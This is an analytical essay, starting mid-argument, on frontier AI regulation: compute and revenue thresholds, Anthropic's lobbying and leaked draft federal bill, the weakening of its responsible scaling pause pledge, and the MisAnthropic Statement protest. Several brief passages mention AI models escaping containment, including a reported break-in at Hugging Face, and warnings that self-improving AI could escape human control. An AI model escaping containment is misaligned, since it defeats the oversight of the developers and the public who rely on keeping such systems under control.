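Legislators can also set the threshold by the computing power used in training. California and New York set it at 10²⁶ operations. A critic quoted in Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic sets it at 10²⁵, although today's frontier models are trained with about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1% of the frontier level could apply to many smaller developers.

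The objection is sound if computing power is the only test. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trains a model above the computing threshold on a budget of $50 million would be exempt. The spending test would cover a company that has billions from investors but no sales, which a revenue test alone would miss. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a similar combination in a House draft, the Great American AI Act, which has a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a revenue threshold for frontier developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

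Regulation can still affect startups that are exempt from it. Many build their products on models that a large company gives away. If that company stops publishing its models because it fears being sued over what others do with them, the startups lose their cheapest source of models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford made a version of this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024. Exemptions can also leave dangers uncovered. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

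### What Anthropic has asked for

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, is only partly right that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, chiefly that the state should not be able to penalise a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, it wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

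Anthropic's changes lowered the bill's costs for every large developer, including Anthropic, without shifting any onto small ones. This looks more like ordinary self-protection than a plan to hurt rivals. Anthropic still ended up more favorable toward the bill than Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all opposed it.

Anthropic's position in 2025 is harder to explain by commercial interest. When Republicans in Congress pushed for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban far too blunt and argued that without a federal plan it would leave the country with no rules (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). The ban would have shielded Anthropic, as well as its competitors, from state laws. That September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI development would not pause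 until Washington acted (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

SB 53 required little new compliance work from Anthropic, which already published most of what the law demanded, but it hurt the company politically, as Sacks showed a month later. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. That pattern is consistent with companies writing their own rules, but also with legislators who are nervous about an unfamiliar technology copying what they know to be feasible.

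In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms. The table compares those terms with the June framework and the principles Amodei published on 30 November, as Hot Air and InfoCom summarise them.

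| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Left open: an agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified government agency, under a defined process |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun the required safeguards |
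| Evaluators | Government standards, and perhaps licences | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government staff or licensed organisations, with employee-like access |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Frontier AI laws overridden, and states barred from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Remain free to be stricter than the federal minimum |

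The draft would have required Commerce to make its own detailed case, and the court would have owed no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have required the judge to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

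Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, according to thezvi. But California uses them to define which risks a developer must plan for and disclose. The draft used them as the condition for stopping a model, which is much more permissive, and also required the danger to be imminent. The break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen far short of that condition, although a separate provision would have required developers to report such an escape.

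The rule would have changed little for its sponsor, Anthropic, which already works with outside evaluators and publishes reports on its models' risks. In exchange for making these practices compulsory, Congress would have removed most state laws specific to frontier AI, including SB 53, and made it difficult to block Anthropic's next model. Rivals would have received the same protection, so the draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants rules to hurt them, and better evidence for the experts' fear of weak rules.

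Limiting the government's power to block has a respectable rationale. By the time the draft leaked, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of its models offline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, noted that the provisions Anthropic had weakened were the ones a hostile president could most easily abuse. He called the draft fairly reasonable and more than other frontier laboratories had offered. But he considered it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members that had been before Congress since July.

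Fear of abuse explains the demanding court procedure, but not why evaluators could certify themselves, when Anthropic had suggested standards and licences in June. Bullock expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome inspection at the lowest price. Fear of abuse also doesn't explain overriding state laws, since a company worried about one hostile administration has little reason to give Washington sole authority. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won, though he credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

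Cimino promised to revise the language on state law and said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, under which companies could still be held liable in court even if they complied. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that his proposals were more detailed and set firmer limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, though some critics want an outright ban on superintelligence.

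His most burdensome proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Commenters in Hot Air suspect that Anthropic wants its competitors to stand still while it catches up. That motive would fit a company that was behind, but the wait would most hurt developers whose new models are best at research, and Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its development tasks. Anthropic's voluntary trial lasts only 14 days, so the law would restrict the company far more than its own policy does.

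Rules that made American developers wait would not apply to Chinese developers. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead, and those controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. They would therefore serve Anthropic's own interests as well as safety, though Amodei says his position has caused trouble with industry partners Anthropic depends on.

### OpenAI, Meta and political money

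OpenAI's record shows a wider gap between its general warnings and its positions on particular laws. TIME reported that in 2022 the company privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for licensing. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws. Later that year, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

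OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal is weak evidence that the company wanted to be regulated. Licensing would have required money and time, but no licensing bill was close to becoming law, so OpenAI risked little by asking for one. When a bill had a realistic chance of passing, OpenAI usually wanted it weakened or the issue handled in another jurisdiction. Before SB 53 passed, the company suggested that California accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. This was a fair request because it would have spared OpenAI duplicated work, but it would also have reduced the state's influence.

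Meta warns less and has opposed regulation more consistently. Laws like SB 1047 threatened to make Meta liable for models it had released for anyone to modify, on top of the usual compliance costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 alongside the startups, which suggests that they expected to lose more from it than they would gain. If rules for frontier models mainly served to hurt small competitors, as the capture theory holds, the richest companies should have lobbied for them.

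The campaign money supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a personal capacity. Meta put $65 million into its own effort for the 2026 midterm elections and later took back $25 million, according to thezvi. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which is on the other side.

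That sum is only a few hours' sales for Anthropic, so it is little evidence of what the company would sacrifice. Where the money went is more informative, because a company that wanted only light rules could have joined Leading the Future or stayed out and let it win. Anthropic also lobbies for ordinary business reasons. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote data-centre development.

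Companies that want federal law to override state laws often cite the burden on small businesses. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument against conflicting rules on verifying users' ages, one of his examples. It is a weaker argument against laws like SB 53, because their main duties don't apply to small businesses.

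### Would a sincere company act differently?

A developer that truly feared its own technology would do much of what critics call self-serving. It would warn loudly and publish alarming test results. It would ask for rules that bind its rivals, because slowing down alone might only let a less careful developer take the lead, and it would want a say in drafting those rules. These actions are therefore weak evidence about a company's motives.

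Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, judged that Clark and Amodei's concern was genuine. He quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company makes building dangerous AI look manageable, and so gives everyone else permission to build it.

Dario Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and researchers with no shares in any AI developer have issued similar warnings. It is therefore unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude, though his stake in the company could still influence which bills he supports.

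The most useful evidence on whether calls for regulation are self-serving comes from cases where safety and profit conflict. A sincere developer should sometimes support a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, and keep supporting the rule after becoming its target. In June, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models. After clashing with the government, it circulated a draft that made the power much harder to use. A company interested only in safety could have insisted on fair procedures while keeping the standard for evaluators high. By November Anthropic was asking for more again, though only after its critics had read the draft.

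Private documents also reveal more than essays, because a company has less reason to protect its image when the public can't see what it asks lawmakers for. The leak counts against Anthropic because the bill it showed Congress was weaker than the framework it showed the public. OpenAI's approach to European officials counts against it in the same way. In Anthropic's favour, Lansing quotes its warning to shareholders that the rules it advocates could slow its growth, and that regulators have already used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than less open competitors.

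Asking for regulation carries less political risk than it did when Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025, so it is now weaker evidence of conviction. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Bullock expects bills stronger than Anthropic's draft in the coming months. If one gives an agency a workable power to stop Claude, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to support it.

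## What does it cost to weaken a commitment?

A developer that promised to pause and then withdrew the promise is easier to accuse of hypocrisy than one that kept training larger models without ever making such a promise, because critics can hold it to its own standard. Even someone who thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI can object to a company that gained trust from a promise and then dropped it.

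The developer's later promises also lose value. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is reliable. Reliable developers drop a difficult promise 20% of the time, because circumstances really do change, and unreliable ones drop it 80% of the time. The listener should then expect this developer to keep such a promise 56% of the time. If it drops one, the estimate of its reliability changes:

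chance that it is reliable = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

The listener's estimate of the chance that the company will keep its next difficult promise falls to 36%. It would have stayed at 56% if the company had promised nothing.

A developer loses less by withdrawing a commitment if it said in advance when it would do so, because it is then using an exception people already knew about. Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is about whether the company had given such a warning.

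### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

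In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

The exceptions grew over time, as the policy texts show.

| Version | Main promise | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
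| 2.2, May 2025 | Not train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | If a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Maintain existing protections, and publish risk reports and safety goals | In most cases, since the remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals do |

The exception in the middle row dates from October 2024. Anthropic put it in a footnote, while the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

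Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself "to the mast", making commitments it could not later abandon.

His defence fits the policy's wording from October 2024 onwards, but it fits the original poorly. The original made an exception for a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, which is a much rarer problem than ordinary commercial rivals. A reader who learned of the pledge in 2023 had good reason to think Anthropic would pause alone.

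### What replaced the pledge, and why

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

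Neither situation is likely to arise often. A clear lead may not last long, since OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation applies.

The new policy adds a check. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it has to explain this in a risk report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

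Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the main reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling the magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and Coinlive attributes the same argument to Kaplan. According to this argument, if one company pauses alone, the total danger stays about the same or rises, because less careful companies take the lead and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

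Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of protection against theft by governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

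The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, write that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, even when the evidence was fairly strong, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

The best objection to Kaplan's reason is that Anthropic knew about it when it made the promise. It already had competitors in 2023, and it wrote the footnote rejecting their behaviour as an excuse. Any developer can say at any time that its rivals will not stop, so a promise it can drop for that reason can be dropped when people most need it. Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before the pledge had forced it to stop. It admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead,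 had "not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable but says it will proceed anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered the loss smaller than many other critics did.

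Some critics say the weakening began earlier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online forum discussion, summarizes their case, listing three commitments that Anthropic removed without openly acknowledging it: to plan for pauses, to define each new level of danger before training models at the level below, and to keep strong protection against theft by insiders.

Anthropic recorded two of these changes in the policy's change log, so the charge of secrecy is too strong for them. It dropped the promise about defining levels in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stronger safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to protect against sophisticated insiders. The promise to arrange the company's finances for a pause does not appear in the log.

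### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's main rivals had already made their commitments depend on what other companies did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said in its Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt the measures only if others adopted similar ones, reasoning that the measures would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them.

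That same month, Google removed a firmer promise from its AI principles, a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revised principles by citing global competition over AI and said democracies should lead its development.

These changes are relevant to GovAI's worry that other developers would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic's two closest rivals had little left to copy, because their frameworks already included an exception for competition. Companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's original pledge might still weaken theirs.

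Coinlive reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission in its tax document for 2024. The mission changed from building general AI that "safely benefits humanity" to ensuring that such AI benefits all of humanity. The new wording is close to the charter OpenAI published in 2018, so the company may simply have been making its documents consistent.

A mission statement commits a company to very little, so removing one word from it is a much smaller change than withdrawing a promise to pause. The wording is also weak evidence of how a company will act, since both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training new models in 2026, after they had weakened their wording.

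### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. At least 80 people signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

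The signatories said Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, despite warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it uses an image of safety to attract investors, staff and the public while quietly weakening its commitments (ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026)), and that it lobbies for rules that serve its own interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York.

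Anthropic's own documents give the first charge good support. In its prospectus, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, complained that the company warns the public about this process and boasts of it to investors as a competitive advantage.

The word "quietly" is the weak point in the second charge, at least for the February change, because Anthropic announced that change on the day it took effect and explained it at length. The word better describes the exception the company added in a footnote in 2024. The record on lobbying is mixed, as the argument over Anthropic's draft federal bill showed.

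The people who signed the statement disagree about AI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. They signed alongside Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* counts among those who want to stop the race. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart also signed. A charge of hypocrisy can unite them because they do not have to agree on what Anthropic should do.

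Some of them had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, had co-founded xAI and since left. xAI's published safety policy set no condition for halting development, the kind of promise he criticised Anthropic for weakening. His criticism could still be correct, but the contrast between the two companies illustrates why a developer might prefer never to make such a promise.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its fullest answer to similar charges was Dario Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin a month earlier. The costly decisions Amodei listed there are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but they do not show why people should rely on its next promise.

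Others who fear the same dangers had already judged Anthropic less harshly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which thezvi published in October, argued that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

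A practical objection to the statement is that if even the most careful developer is too careless, stronger rules for all developers would address the danger directly, while a campaign against that one company might help its less careful rivals. The signatories could reply that people tolerate the race because of Anthropic's reputation. The Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

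### Why the share sale settles little

Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had first proposed, so the statement did not wreck the offering. But banks collect orders before they set a price, and by the evening of 18 November the press was already reporting likely prices of $83 to $85. Investors had also known about the February change for nine months, so a protest about it gave them little reason to change what they would pay.

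Investors might also have gained from the broken promise even if it damaged a valuable reputation. Say that Anthropic's reputation for safety was worth $100 billion to shareholders, and that dropping the pledge destroyed a fifth of it. Say also that the pledge had a 5% chance of forcing a pause that would have cost $600 billion:

change in the company's value = (5% × $600 billion) − (20% × $100 billion) = $30 billion − $20 billion = +$10 billion

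These invented figures show how a company's market price can rise when it breaks a promise, even though doing so damages a very valuable reputation. The price combines the gain from breaking the promise with the loss of reputation, so it cannot show the size of either one.

### Who noticed?

Customers kept buying Claude. Thezvi's *AI #163* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 58%, from $19 billion at the end of February 2026 to $30 billion by early April. If many businesses had bought Claude because of the pause pledge, some should have hesitated when it was weakened.

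The timing makes this weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic changed its policy in the same week that it publicly refused to drop its limits on military use. Most people who read about Anthropic that week read about a company keeping its word, so the policy change got much less attention than it might have in a quieter month.

Staff were worried, but mainly about the race itself. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he said in a post that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He did not cite the policy change in the post, but the belief he criticised is close to Kaplan's reason for it. Both assume that a careful company must stay near the front.

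In July, employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Signing did not necessarily mean opposing their employer, since Anthropic also said it wanted the coordination the letter asked for. Anthropic's employees probably would not have supplied almost half the names if they had stopped caring about safety.

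Politicians had more dramatic events to react to than a weakened commitment. After Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins, the British minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence (City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX". An official who believes that will not punish a company for giving up a promise to pause. Legislators who favour regulation could argue that the change shows even a willing company cannot restrain itself alone, and Anthropic makes much the same argument.

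Safety organisations and writers noticed the change most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated it as a question of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments because it had never corrected the impression that the pause was binding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. One reader of thezvi's discussion fairly asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

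Yudkowsky's reaction also shows why the loss of trust is uneven. People who never trusted the developer have no trust to lose, and customers who buy Claude to write software may never have heard of the pledge. Confidence falls most among people who believed the promise and kept track of it. This group is small, but Anthropic recruits from it and depends on its members to vouch for the company to governments.

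### Promise less, or make promises binding?

One lesson is that developers should promise only what they expect to do. Williams and Freund come close to this view. They compare openly dropping the pledge with two alternatives: pausing alone and falling behind, or keeping the pledge and then using the exception. The last option would tempt the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. They prefer honesty about the constraints, though they would have liked Anthropic to add more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

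Promising only what a company already plans to do is honest, but it removes the pressure to do more. Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, because it could not otherwise have met its own conditions. The new public goals may replace some of that pressure, but Anthropic sets them and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists four further versions between April and July, so outsiders have to keep checking which promises still apply.

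The opposite lesson is that promises should be harder to withdraw. Hart won his Nobel for work on contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Under Anthropic's policy, the company has that right. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic could require that consent for any change that weakens a safeguard, or delay such a change by several months to give staff and legislators time to object.

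Law can bind a company more firmly than a voluntary promise does, as long as it covers the promises that matter. Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models, where some of the most serious dangers could arise.

A binding agreement among all the leading developers would answer Kaplan's objection, because no company would have to stop alone. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of an industry-wide slowdown or temporary pause, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The Associated Press reported that by September, OpenAI had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. Legality matters because competition law may forbid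 rivals to agree on a slowdown, and verification matters because a company that cannot check whether the others have stopped has little reason to stop itself.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, thinks rules and new laws will not be enough unless the companies' culture changes. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to get around a rule will find a way. This is a good reason to doubt that enforcement alone can make a careless company careful, but culture is harder for outsiders to inspect than a written promise. Anthropic's 14-day rule on using new frontier models for research is a much smaller promise than the one it withdrew, but METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell whether Anthropic keeps it.
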